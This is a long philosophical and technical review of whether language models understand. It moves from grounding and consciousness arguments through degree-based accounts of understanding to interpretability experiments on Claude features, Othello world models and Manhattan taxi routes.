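*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this kind of scepticism its best-known name. "Stochastic" means random, and the phrase suggests a bird that repeats likely combinations of words. Goldstein and Levinstein reconstruct the argument as follows. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next word, and a system comes to represent the world only if something selects for that. Therefore, language models don't represent the world, and their text recombines patterns in a sophisticated but meaningless way.

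The argument rests on inferring what a trained system can do from what its training rewards, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet people can do algebra. Goldstein and Levinstein add that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. Some grasp of physics helps in predicting the next word of a physics textbook, so training that rewards only prediction may also select for that grasp. They also think the argument would count against human understanding, since much human learning consists of picking up statistical patterns.

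These replies show that training on prediction could produce an understanding of physics, but not that it has done so in any particular model. To show that, researchers have to look inside the model, and the best-known attempts are the experiments on models' internal representations of board games.

Some philosophers doubt that learning to predict text is enough for understanding. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin, who argues that predicting tokens is the wrong kind of goal to give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that later training can give them this function. When people rank a model's responses, they favour accurate ones, so this training selects internal states partly for how well they help the model get facts right. But people who can't tell a true statement about medieval tax law from a plausible false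 one will reward plausibility, so this reply depends on how well the rankers can judge accuracy.

Because of this dependence, the requirement can probably be met by degrees. Training selects strongly for tracking whatever affects the text or its ratings, and weakly for everything else. A model might represent chess positions well and the smell of rain hardly at all. Goldstein and Levinstein say that several conditions for representing the world come in degrees. They suggest that even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of them slightly, and that language models meet them to a higher degree.

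### Symbol grounding

The octopus and the parrot both draw on a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains it with his example of a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese symbols, so the person never learns what any of them mean. Harnad argues that symbols can mean something to the person using them only if some of them connect with something other than symbols, such as what the person sees and does. By this argument, a system trained only on text has only symbols, so nothing it writes means anything to it.

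In *Understanding AI*, the philosopher Holger Lyre (2024) accepts that understanding needs grounding but argues that there are three kinds of grounding, each of which comes in degrees. Functional grounding concerns the role that a word or internal state plays in the system's own workings, social grounding concerns the system's place in a community of speakers, and causal grounding concerns its contact with the things that words are about. Lyre concludes that language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding, and therefore understand the language they generate "at least in an elementary sense".

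People vary in the same way, according to Lyre. Newborns and patients with severe dementia have little or no grounding, and future AI systems might have more than healthy adults.

Lyre's account explains why the arguments so far have seemed to be about different things. Piantadosi and Hill defend functional grounding, Mandelkern and Linzen rely on social and causal links, and the octopus lacks direct causal contact. The account is less convincing as a measurement, because Lyre offers no way to tell decent grounding from weak grounding, or to say how much of one kind would make up for a lack of another. Indirect grounding is also not obviously a smaller amount of direct grounding, since a historian whose connection with Napoleon is entirely indirect may understand him better than his valet did.

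Indirect contact with the world through text can leave out which direction is "left" and which is "right". Someone learning the words from text alone might read that they are opposites, that most people write with the right hand, and that the heart is slightly to the left. They could have the two words swapped and still agree with every sentence, as long as they pictured the whole world in mirror image. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several different sets of things can share one structure, so structure alone may not settle what a word refers to. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, goes further and argues that an "inherent ambiguity barrier" stops language models from tying words to definite concepts, and so from understanding anything they write.

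A little contact with the world may be enough to remove much of this ambiguity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, small grids of zeros containing a single 1 and asked it to name the direction of the 1. After seeing examples only for northerly and easterly directions, the model could also name southerly and westerly ones. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the grids so that the directions no longer matched ordinary usage, as long as the examples were consistent. Similarly, after seeing examples that matched shades of red with numerical colour codes, it could find the codes for blues.

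GPT-3 seems to have learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few fixed points to apply them to the grid. The grids were made of text too, so the experiment doesn't show that the model connected "north" with actual north. But it does show how a person with a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could be much closer to understanding Chinese than a person without one, because the first person could learn a great deal from a few pictures. If Harnad's argument is sound, it requires some connection between words and things outside the dictionary, and a system might have that connection for many words, for few, or for none.

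### What images and tools change

The leading language models no longer learn only from text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, which process words and images in one shared space, so that a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" have related representations. They think this makes the grounding objection fragile, because it would apply only to older models whose design is much the same as that of the newer ones. Nonzero gives the example of a person who points a phone at an apple and asks what it is. The model will name it and suggest desserts to make with it.

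Giving a model photographs would not have changed Searle's mind, since the man in the room would receive each one as another sheet of numbers. Durt similarly argues that a language model receives a video file only as more symbols to relate to other symbols. But the human brain also receives coded signals from the eyes, not the objects themselves. If converting light into a code ruled out contact with the world, people would have no contact with it either. A critic therefore has to explain what is special about the human code. Searle's answer is that the brain has the right causal powers, but this only gives a name to what needs explaining.

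Images are only a partial solution, however. They don't help with a word like "justice", and matching a picture of an apple to a word is a small part of understanding apples. Millière and Buckner report Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that what matters is whether training gave the model's internal states the function of tracking the world. A model could receive pictures and still learn only which captions people tend to write under them.

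Tools may matter more than pictures because they can give a model evidence of its mistakes. When a model writes and runs a program, any error message it gets back is text, but the content depends on what the program did. The octopus only listens, so it gets no such evidence. It would be in a much better position if it could ask the islanders to move the catapult's arm and report what happened. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention PaLM-E, a Google system that combines a language model with a robot arm and can pick out a bag of crisps on request.

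Whether such contact helps depends on what the model is supposed to understand. A model that runs code has about as direct contact with computer programs as a human programmer has. A web search about San Francisco gives it more text by other people, which may be more recent but provides no more direct contact with the city.

### Does understanding require consciousness?

A person who finally gets a joke usually feels the moment when it makes sense. Some philosophers think that no system can understand anything without conscious experience of this sort. In its simplest form, their argument is that language models are not conscious and therefore understand nothing.

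By 2010 Searle was saying that the Chinese Room showed that a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality", where intentionality means being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that his original argument doesn't directly support this shift from understanding to consciousness and intentionality. Terry Horgan endorses the later version, and holds that thoughts are about things in the full sense only if there is something it is like to have them. Harnad agrees that even a robot whose symbols connect with the world lacks the feeling of understanding.

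Philosophers who deny that understanding requires conscious experience point out that we credit toddlers and dogs with understanding some words without first settling what their experience is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer 12, but your conscious experience is of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. Your answer and the process that produced it are right, but the experience is wrong. If we say that you understood the question, then your understanding did not depend on that experience.

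Lyre sets consciousness aside because of semantic priming experiments, in which a word that people don't consciously notice can affect how they respond to a related word afterwards. The brain apparently processes some meaning without awareness. This is good evidence that not every step has to be conscious, but weaker evidence against Horgan's view, because the people in these experiments are conscious beings who understand the same words consciously at other times.

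The argument's other premise is that language models aren't conscious, and nobody knows how to test it. Asking them doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ChatGPT, in 2024, answered that it understood English and, a few questions later, that it lacked genuine comprehension. Nonzero therefore proposes a definition that leaves experience out, under which a system understands if it processes information in broadly the way human brains do when people have the experience of understanding. This makes the question easier to investigate, but it doesn't show that people are wrong to care about the experience.

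If understanding requires consciousness, a system without consciousness understands nothing, however good its answers become. Even then, consciousness would not explain why some conscious beings understand more than others. Searle was fully conscious when he read both German and English, but he understood the English better because he knew more of the words and could draw more conclusions from them. A language model might know the words and draw the conclusions whether or not it is conscious.

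The requirement may also hold for some targets only. It is far more plausible for grief than for a chess opening.

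## What would it mean for understanding to come in degrees?

In his 1967 paper, Weizenbaum argued that nobody ever understands another person completely. How people interpret a sentence depends on their existing beliefs, which come from everything that has happened to them. Any two people share some experiences, if only that of having been born, so they have some basis for understanding each other. But no two lives are alike. To be certain that someone had understood a remark, you would have to perceive all of that person's beliefs, which Weizenbaum thought would amount to sharing their entire life. He concluded that there can be "no total understanding and no absolutely reliable test of understanding".

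Weizenbaum thought that people understand each other "to within acceptable tolerances". If a machine had to have the same mental images as the poet to understand a poem, he argued, then by that standard no person would understand any other. He thought "acceptable" was the important word, because what is acceptable depends on the purpose. A waiter who brings the right coffee has understood the order well enough, even if he has no idea that the customer was up all night with a sick child. People who say that no machine will ever understand a certain idea can therefore mean, at most, that the idea relates to purposes they consider inappropriate for machines.

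This argument covers only the understanding of what somebody says or writes. Understanding noughts and crosses doesn't require knowing anyone's life history, and a patient person could learn the best move in every position and the reason for it. Total understanding may be possible for a few simple things, but for most things people have to settle for understanding enough.

### Did Weizenbaum change his mind?

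Weizenbaum seems much more pessimistic in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a passage reprinted on the website Today in Science History, he writes that computers' intelligence must always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns".

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and listed as one of its main points that computers can't be made to reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied that he had argued this and pointed to a sentence in the book saying he could see no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. His narrower claim was that a computer's intelligence must be alien "with respect to a certain range of human affairs", because it gets its knowledge from a different experience of the world.

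The two positions are mostly compatible. If understanding depends on shared experience, a machine that has never been a child or lost a parent has little basis for understanding people who have. In 1967 Weizenbaum allowed that some purposes might be inappropriate for machines, and in 1976 he said which ones. He argues in the book's introduction (recorded for a podcast by the programmer Avdi Grimm, 2023) that therapists must take part in a patient's experience of a problem and come to understand it largely through empathy. He was answering Kenneth Colby and other psychiatrists, who hoped that a program like DOCTOR could treat several hundred patients an hour. He also repeats there that people share contexts only to a limited extent.

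Weizenbaum did change his mind about how machines compare with people. In 1967 he wrote that a machine dealing with an idea foreign to it was no more handicapped than he was, as a man, in trying to understand female jealousy. This treats the gap between people and machines as comparable to the gaps between people. By 1976 he thought that computers and men "are not species of the same genus", which is closer to the view that they differ in kind.

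He also became less willing to use the word "understand" for programs. He concluded in the 1967 paper that his programs "understood what they were being told". *The Limits of Computation*, an essay about ELIZA, quotes him complaining in 1987 that computer scientists speak readily of systems that understand, without recognising how naive their idea of understanding is. According to the same essay, he granted in 1976 that computers might reach some correct decisions as judges or psychiatrists, but thought they would reach them on a basis that no human being should accept. This objection to giving computers such work would still apply if they understood the cases well.

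### What can a person have more of?

Someone either knows that it is raining or doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know this while knowing very little else about rain. Understanding the American Civil War is different, because the subject has many parts that depend on one another. Philosophers have proposed several ways in which a person could understand such a subject more or less fully.

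One way understanding can vary is in breadth, or how much of the subject a person covers. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon note that a wider subject is more demanding because it has more propositions to believe and more relations between them to grasp. But someone could memorise the date and place of every battle in the Civil War without knowing why the war began.

That person lacks connectedness. Jonathan Kvanvig, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. A student who knows a tenth of the facts but sees how the blockade of Southern ports led to a shortage of money may understand the war better than the person with the list of battles.

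The connections also have to be real. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs may all support one another and explain everything to the theorist's satisfaction. Stephen Grimm, who also worked on the review by Chen and colleagues, therefore holds that understanding involves grasping dependencies in the world, such as causes, and not just logical links between beliefs.

Philosophers dispute how accurate someone has to be to understand something. Physicists explain motion with frictionless planes, which don't exist. Some philosophers think such useful falsehoods can be part of understanding, including Catherine Elgin, who argues that much of science and art aims at understanding rather than knowledge. Others reply that the false parts of an idealisation are never what makes it helpful.

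A person can also be right about how things are without being able to say how they could have been different. Robert Nozick wrote that explaining something shows its actual connections, while understanding it "locates it in a network of possibility". Someone who understands why a fuse blew can say what would have happened if the heater had been off when the kettle went on. Alison Hills similarly connects understanding why something is so with abilities, such as explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. A person may be able to do these things for a few cases or for many.

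In *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006), Grimm argued that it is. Even if he is right, and even though people don't usually speak of knowing a fact a little, understanding could still come in degrees, because a whole can come in degrees when its parts do not. A jigsaw can be a third finished, though each piece is either in place or missing. If understanding the Civil War consists of knowing many facts and how they connect, the degree view could be right about the war even if the binary view is right about each connection.

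Christoph Baumberger combines several of these ideas in *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019). On his account, people understand a subject through a theory only if they are sufficiently committed to that theory. How well they understand the subject depends on how well they can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how well justified their commitment is. Context determines how much is enough to say simply that they understand.

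### Where to draw the line

A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun. The same answer would not be enough in an astrophysics seminar, and the students there might fall short in front of a panel of experts. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses this example to show that we may stop saying someone understands because the standard has become stricter, even though the person's grasp of the subject is the same.

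Standards have varied just as widely over time. Many scholars now think "understanding" is the best translation of *episteme*, the word Plato and Aristotle used for a very high intellectual achievement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, full *episteme* for Plato seems to require tracing things back to the Form of the Good, which is part of the most basic level of reality. Today people say they understand why a cup of coffee spilled if they saw a knee hit the table.

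If the threshold depends on context, two people can agree about everything a program can do and still disagree about whether it understands. It also becomes easy for a critic to cheat by raising the standard whenever a program meets it, or for an enthusiast to cheat by lowering it until the program passes. One protection is to check first whether people meet the standard, as Weizenbaum did with the demand for identical mental images.

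### A logic of better and worse understanding

Wei also provides a formal logic for statements about who understands something better than whom. It has a series of standards numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and anyone who meets one standard also meets all the lower ones. If φ is a fact, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, the formula

Uᵢⁿφ

means that person i meets standard n for understanding why φ is the case. The person's degree of understanding, degᵢ(φ), is the highest standard they meet, or zero if they meet none. Person i understands why φ better than person j if

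degᵢ(φ) > degⱼ(φ), and j knows that φ is the case.

The levels follow a spectrum described by the philosopher Kareem Khalifa. Level 1 is minimal understanding, level 2 is everyday understanding, and a typical scientist's understanding is at some higher level. Ideal understanding means meeting every standard in the endless series, so the logic can describe it without implying that anyone has it.

To reach a given level of understanding, a person needs a single explanation, ranked at least that high, that covers every possibility they can't rule out. Suppose someone can explain how lightning would have started a forest fire, and how an arsonist would have, but can't tell which did. The explanation "one or the other" covers both cases, but Wei ranks it below each of the two it combines because it doesn't specify the cause.

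Wei shows that if the number of levels is limited, "better" can be defined entirely in yes-or-no terms. Person i understands why φ better than person j exactly when j knows that φ and there is some level that i meets and j doesn't. With unlimited levels, no such definition works, because a formula can mention only finitely many of them. A ranking by degrees and a series of yes-or-no standards can therefore describe the same facts. Someone who holds the binary view has to explain why one of these standards, rather than any of the others, marks the difference between understanding and not understanding.

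The logic offers no basis for that choice. Wei leaves open whether a higher standard requires an explanation that is more specific, better integrated, or able to hold up under more "what if" questions. The logic also ranks everyone who knows a fact on a single scale, so that any two of them either tie or one ranks above the other. That works only after someone has decided how to weigh the different merits of an explanation.

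### What makes understanding deeper?

Chen and colleagues describe two main accounts of understanding, one based on internal models and the other on abilities. "Deeper" understanding means something different in each account, and adding a requirement of causal history or experience changes its meaning again.

| What matters | What deeper understanding involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model | More basic principles | Knowing Newton's laws as well as Kepler's |
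| Abilities | Better or broader performance | Giving reliable answers in unfamiliar conditions |
| Causal history | More, more direct or more accurate contact with the target | Learning about strawberries from pictures as well as words |
| Experience | Wider or more intense experience | Having tasted strawberries |

Kepler's laws describe how planets move, and you can derive them from Newton's laws, which also cover falling objects. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a model that includes Newton's laws is therefore deeper than one that includes only Kepler's. But an astronomer who used only Kepler's laws might predict the position of Mars almost as well, so testing predictions of Mars's position might not reveal the difference in depth.

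Both main accounts of understanding have problems. One says that a system understands something if it has an internal model of it. But someone's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation even though the person keeps misapplying it, and Chen and colleagues think we would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. The model presumably also has to affect what the system does. The other account treats understanding as an ability, but it is hard to decide which ability a set of correct answers reveals. A program that predicts how objects fall in a vacuum might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum.

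Developers sometimes train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Even if the two gave identical answers, the student's contact with the world would be less direct. Someone who thinks this causal history makes the student understand less has to accept a difference in understanding that no test of the models' answers could detect.

Experience may be only a means to understanding. Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means more than the dictionary definition. Perhaps feeling love is part of understanding it. Or perhaps understanding love is having a good internal model of it, and feeling love is just the only way to build one. In the second case, a machine that somehow got the same model without feeling love would still understand it.

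### Ten more questions for LOOK-UP

Suppose the test of falling distances that divided Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode had 100 questions, so that LOOK-UP got 83 right and EQUATION 76. Now add ten questions about times that are not in LOOK-UP's table, none of which it can answer. If EQUATION gets eight right, which is about its usual rate, the new totals out of 110 are:

LOOK-UP: 83 + 0 = 83

EQUATION: 76 + 8 = 84

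Ten extra questions are enough to reverse the order. If Dr Benchmark goes by the total, he has to change his mind about which program understands falling objects more deeply, although neither program has changed. He could reply that the first test was too narrow, but then he needs a reason for including some questions and leaving out others. Chen and colleagues think questions about new cases matter because they help show whether a system has a general ability or has only stored the answers.

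EQUATION has an even greater advantage on "what if" questions. On the Moon, the acceleration due to gravity is about 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 9.8, so changing one number in EQUATION's formula gives a fall of 3.2 metres in two seconds. LOOK-UP would need a new table. Neither program can work out how far a feather would fall in air, because EQUATION's formula has no term for air resistance and LOOK-UP's table has no entries for feathers.

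LOOK-UP may have an advantage besides its higher score on the original questions. If its entries come from real measurements, it is directly connected to particular falling objects, and Chen and colleagues think this might justify crediting it with understanding a narrow target. They don't say where EQUATION's formula came from. Requiring experience doesn't help to choose between the two programs, since presumably neither experiences anything.

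### Why some systems can't be ranked

LOOK-UP is more accurate about the cases in its table, but EQUATION can deal with more cases. Wilkenfeld (2017) argues in *Muddy understanding* that accuracy and ability are independent criteria for judging how good someone's understanding is. If so, one system can be ahead on accuracy while another is ahead on ability.

Suppose three programs answer two sets of questions about a city's water supply. One set is about facts, such as which pipe serves the hospital, and the other is about what would happen if someone closed a valve. The scores are invented and are out of 100.

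| Program | Facts | "What if" questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 30 |

Program C is worse than both of the others on both sets, so it comes last however much each set counts. To rank A against B, one has to decide how much the facts matter. Let w be the share of the total that depends on the facts, so that 1 − w depends on the "what if" questions. The totals are:

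A: 90w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 50w

B: 70w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 10w

A is ahead only if 60w is greater than 40, so facts have to count for more than two-thirds of the total. Someone compiling a directory of pipes might give facts that much weight, but an engineer deciding which valves to close after a pipe bursts probably wouldn't.

The right weights also depend on how hard the questions are. Suppose someone replaces the "what if" questions with harder ones, and the scores on them halve to 20 for A and 40 for B. If facts count for 60% of the total on both tests, B leads by 74 to 70 on the original test but A leads by 62 to 58 on the harder one, even though neither program has changed.

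A threshold doesn't avoid the problem. If understanding the water supply requires an average score of 60, both A and B pass. If it requires at least 50 on each set, only B passes. People need to agree on the form of the standard, as well as how high it is, before they can say that one of them understands and the other doesn't.

Someone who holds the degree view can accept all this and still say that B understands the water supply better than C, and that whether B understands it better than A depends on the purpose. Weizenbaum's point about what counts as acceptable understanding therefore applies to rankings too. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most when people use a program as a tool, and that its internal model may matter most when they study it to learn about chess. For a therapist or companion, causal history and experience plausibly matter more.

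Developers face a trade-off of this kind when they train a model on text that another model wrote. Chen and colleagues note that such text can improve performance while weakening the model's connection with the world. Whether the model understands more as a result depends on how much that connection counts toward understanding.

### Could there be a sharp entrance?

The binary and degree views could both be partly right if a system must meet an all-or-nothing condition to understand anything, and systems that meet it understand to different degrees. Searle held a view like this, accepting degrees of understanding but maintaining that computers understand nothing. Wei's logic also has a threshold. A bystander who knows that the Earth orbits the Sun but has no explanation of why does not reach level 1, and Wei declines to count this knowledge as minimal understanding.

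Understanding could have a sharp lower limit without the binary view being even partly right. A car is either stationary or moving, but speed is still a matter of degree, because a slow car just has less of it than a fast one. The mixed position adds something to the degree view only if what is required to understand at all differs from what varies among those that understand.

Consciousness would be a condition of this kind if understanding requires it, and the commitment that Baumberger requires is another. Consider a student who believes the theory of evolution is false but answers every exam question about it correctly. She can use the theory, and it fits the facts. On Baumberger's account, she still doesn't understand the history of life through the theory, because she isn't committed to it. Many teachers would say she understands the theory perfectly well but doesn't believe it.

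Baumberger's condition may not set a sharp threshold, since he requires people to be *sufficiently* committed, and commitment can be stronger or weaker. On Lyre's account, the grounding of words in the world, another possible requirement, also comes in degrees. A requirement of commitment is hard to apply to a base language model, because the model can continue an astrologer's column or an astronomer's lecture, and it isn't clear which theory of the planets, if any, it is committed to. Later training that makes its answers more consistent might give it something closer to a commitment, but probably only gradually.

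A third program for predicting falls, FILL-IN, makes it harder to find a point between LOOK-UP and EQUATION where understanding begins. FILL-IN has a table with one entry per second. For times in between, it draws a straight line between the two nearest entries and reads off the distance. If we ignore air resistance, the table gives 19.6 metres for two seconds and 44.1 for three, so FILL-IN's answer for two and a half seconds is about 31.9 metres, while EQUATION's is 30.6. With an entry for every tenth of a second, the two programs would never differ by more than about a centimetre within the range of the table.

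If a system must be able to answer new questions to understand at all, LOOK-UP fails the condition and EQUATION meets it. FILL-IN meets it more or less well, depending on how fine its table is. Someone with a model-based account might instead require the law itself, which FILL-IN lacks, though each of FILL-IN's straight lines is also a relationship between time and distance and is roughly right for a short stretch. For falling objects, then, neither main account gives much support to a sharp threshold for understanding. The mixed position is more plausible if understanding requires something like consciousness and consciousness is all-or-nothing.

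FILL-IN does much worse outside its table. If the entries stop at five seconds and the program extends its last straight line, it predicts a fall of 343 metres in ten seconds, while EQUATION predicts 490. Some sceptics suspect that language models work similarly, filling in between familiar examples and failing far from them. Anyone can see where FILL-IN's table ends and ask about a longer fall, but it is much harder to know which questions are far from anything in a language model's training text.

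## What do the internal workings of language models show?

For short falls, FILL-IN and EQUATION give almost the same answers, and the surest way to tell them apart is to look inside both programs and see which one contains a table. A language model is much harder to inspect because it consists of billions of unlabelled weights. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those weights compute. If understanding consists in having the right internal model, their findings are the most direct evidence of whether a language model understands.

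Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as grasping connections and sort the findings into three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts and keeps track of facts that change. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that produces them all.

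### Reading a network and checking the reading

While a network processes a text, each of its units produces a number, called its activation. The activations of one layer form a long list. If researchers suspect that a layer carries some piece of information, such as whether the text mentions a politician, they can train a probe to find it. A probe is a small separate program that receives the activations and has to predict the answer. The simplest type, a linear probe, computes

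w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and b is a fixed number. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and a total above zero counts as a yes. If it does well on texts outside its training examples, the layer carries the information in a form that is easy to extract.

Finding information in a model with a probe is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds, because the model may not use that information. A flagpole's shadow carries information about the time of day, but the flagpole doesn't use it. A probe can find some information about the input even in a network with random weights.

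Researchers therefore follow a probe with an intervention. They set the activations to what those would be if the answer were different, let the network continue, and see whether its output changes to match. Strengthening or weakening a pattern of activity is called steering, and switching off part of the network is called ablation. A large enough change to the activations will alter any network's output, so good researchers predict a specific effect and compare the result with that of a random change.

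### Concepts as features

Researchers usually describe a feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. Networks seem to have many more features than units, so the directions overlap and a single unit contributes to many features. This overlap is called superposition. To separate the features, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a much longer list of features, using only a few at a time.

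In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, it became active for the bridge's name, for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", for text in several languages, and for pictures. The feature was most active only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

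ELIZA and n-gram models treat "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the orange bridge in San Francisco" as unrelated strings of words. Claude 3 Sonnet processes them partly through the same internal state, which affects what it writes. But the experiment set the feature to ten times its observed maximum, far outside normal operation, so the result is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it usually does.

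Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made more precise changes to a small Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. They then replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was asked. When they replaced features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

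A change taken from English worked in Chinese, which we would have no reason to expect if the model had stored separate statistics for each language. However, the synonym features had to be about six times as active as normal, and the model treated English as the default in some respects.

Features are limited evidence of understanding for two reasons. Researchers still dispute whether autoencoders find the features a model uses, because some apparent features may be statistical artefacts. A feature's strength also doesn't measure how well the model understands anything. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the strength of a feature for a particular thing reflects how relevant that thing is to the text. A model could have an excellent feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and still give the wrong opening date.

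### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have memorised a similar sentence, or it may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues investigated this using circuit tracing, a method described in their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced part of the original network with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then graphed which features affect which others. Because the graph describes this replacement rather than the original model, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening on the original.

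The graph for this prompt contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, it named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

A memorised sentence would have no separate Texas step to replace, so this is good evidence that the model combined two facts. The researchers found that it also used a shortcut alongside the two steps. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a review by Keller and Eisenmann (2026), concludes from research of this kind that language models contain circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning.

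The same method showed that the model can represent possible rhymes before it starts a line, even though it writes one token at a time. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the next line with "habit" instead. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After a first line about rain, for example, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green." Making the same change later in the line had no effect.

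The model therefore sometimes chooses a word in advance and writes towards it, which programs like Mark V. Shaney never do. How often this happens is unclear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. More generally, their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, so the experiments show that these mechanisms exist but not that they are typical.

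### A board the network never saw

The fact that Dallas is in Texas stays the same, but a system that follows a game has to keep track of facts that change with every move. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so you can't work out its current colour just from the move that placed it.

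Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as E3 or D6, without the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, the move the network rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. In games it had not encountered, that network's top move was illegal 0.02% of the time.

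The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20%. A slightly more complex probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

For the intervention, they changed the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors by this standard before the change and 0.12 after it. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play, for which the network couldn't have copied its moves from any game. For those boards, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

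The linear probes had failed because the researchers had not labelled the discs from the point of view of the player about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed for "mine" and "yours" instead. Their linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, and they could flip a disc in the model's internal board by adding a single direction to the activations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later found very similar boards inside larger and more recent models.

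A sceptic might compare the network to a climate simulation. A classifier could find jet streams in the simulation's numbers, but nobody would say that the simulation understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the network's board has a simple, readable form and causes its moves. This answers the suspicion that the probe invented the board, but it is less convincing as evidence of understanding, because jet streams also affect the simulated weather. Someone who accepts a purely model-based account of understanding may have to say that the simulation understands a little, or add a requirement that only the Othello network meets.

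The network doesn't rely on its internal board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, it often worked out the legal moves before the layer where it finished computing the board. Late in a game most empty squares are likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the internal board still changed the moves in these positions, which suggests that the network was using both methods at once.

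### A good map and a lost taxi

In some games, a program can make legal moves almost all the time without keeping any record of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

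They looked for a similar problem in networks trained on routes through Manhattan between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. They wrote each route as a list of directions, such as north or southwest. One network, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. This network and another trained on random routes predicted legal turns nearly every time, and probes could usually identify the taxi's location.

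Vafa and colleagues then gave the networks two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. A coherent map would allow the same onward journeys after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 on this test and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. The street map they drew to best fit the second network's routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets.

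Detours exposed the shortest-route network's weakness. When the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with random legal ones, its share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 8%. The random-route network still completed 74% of journeys when they replaced three-quarters of its moves.

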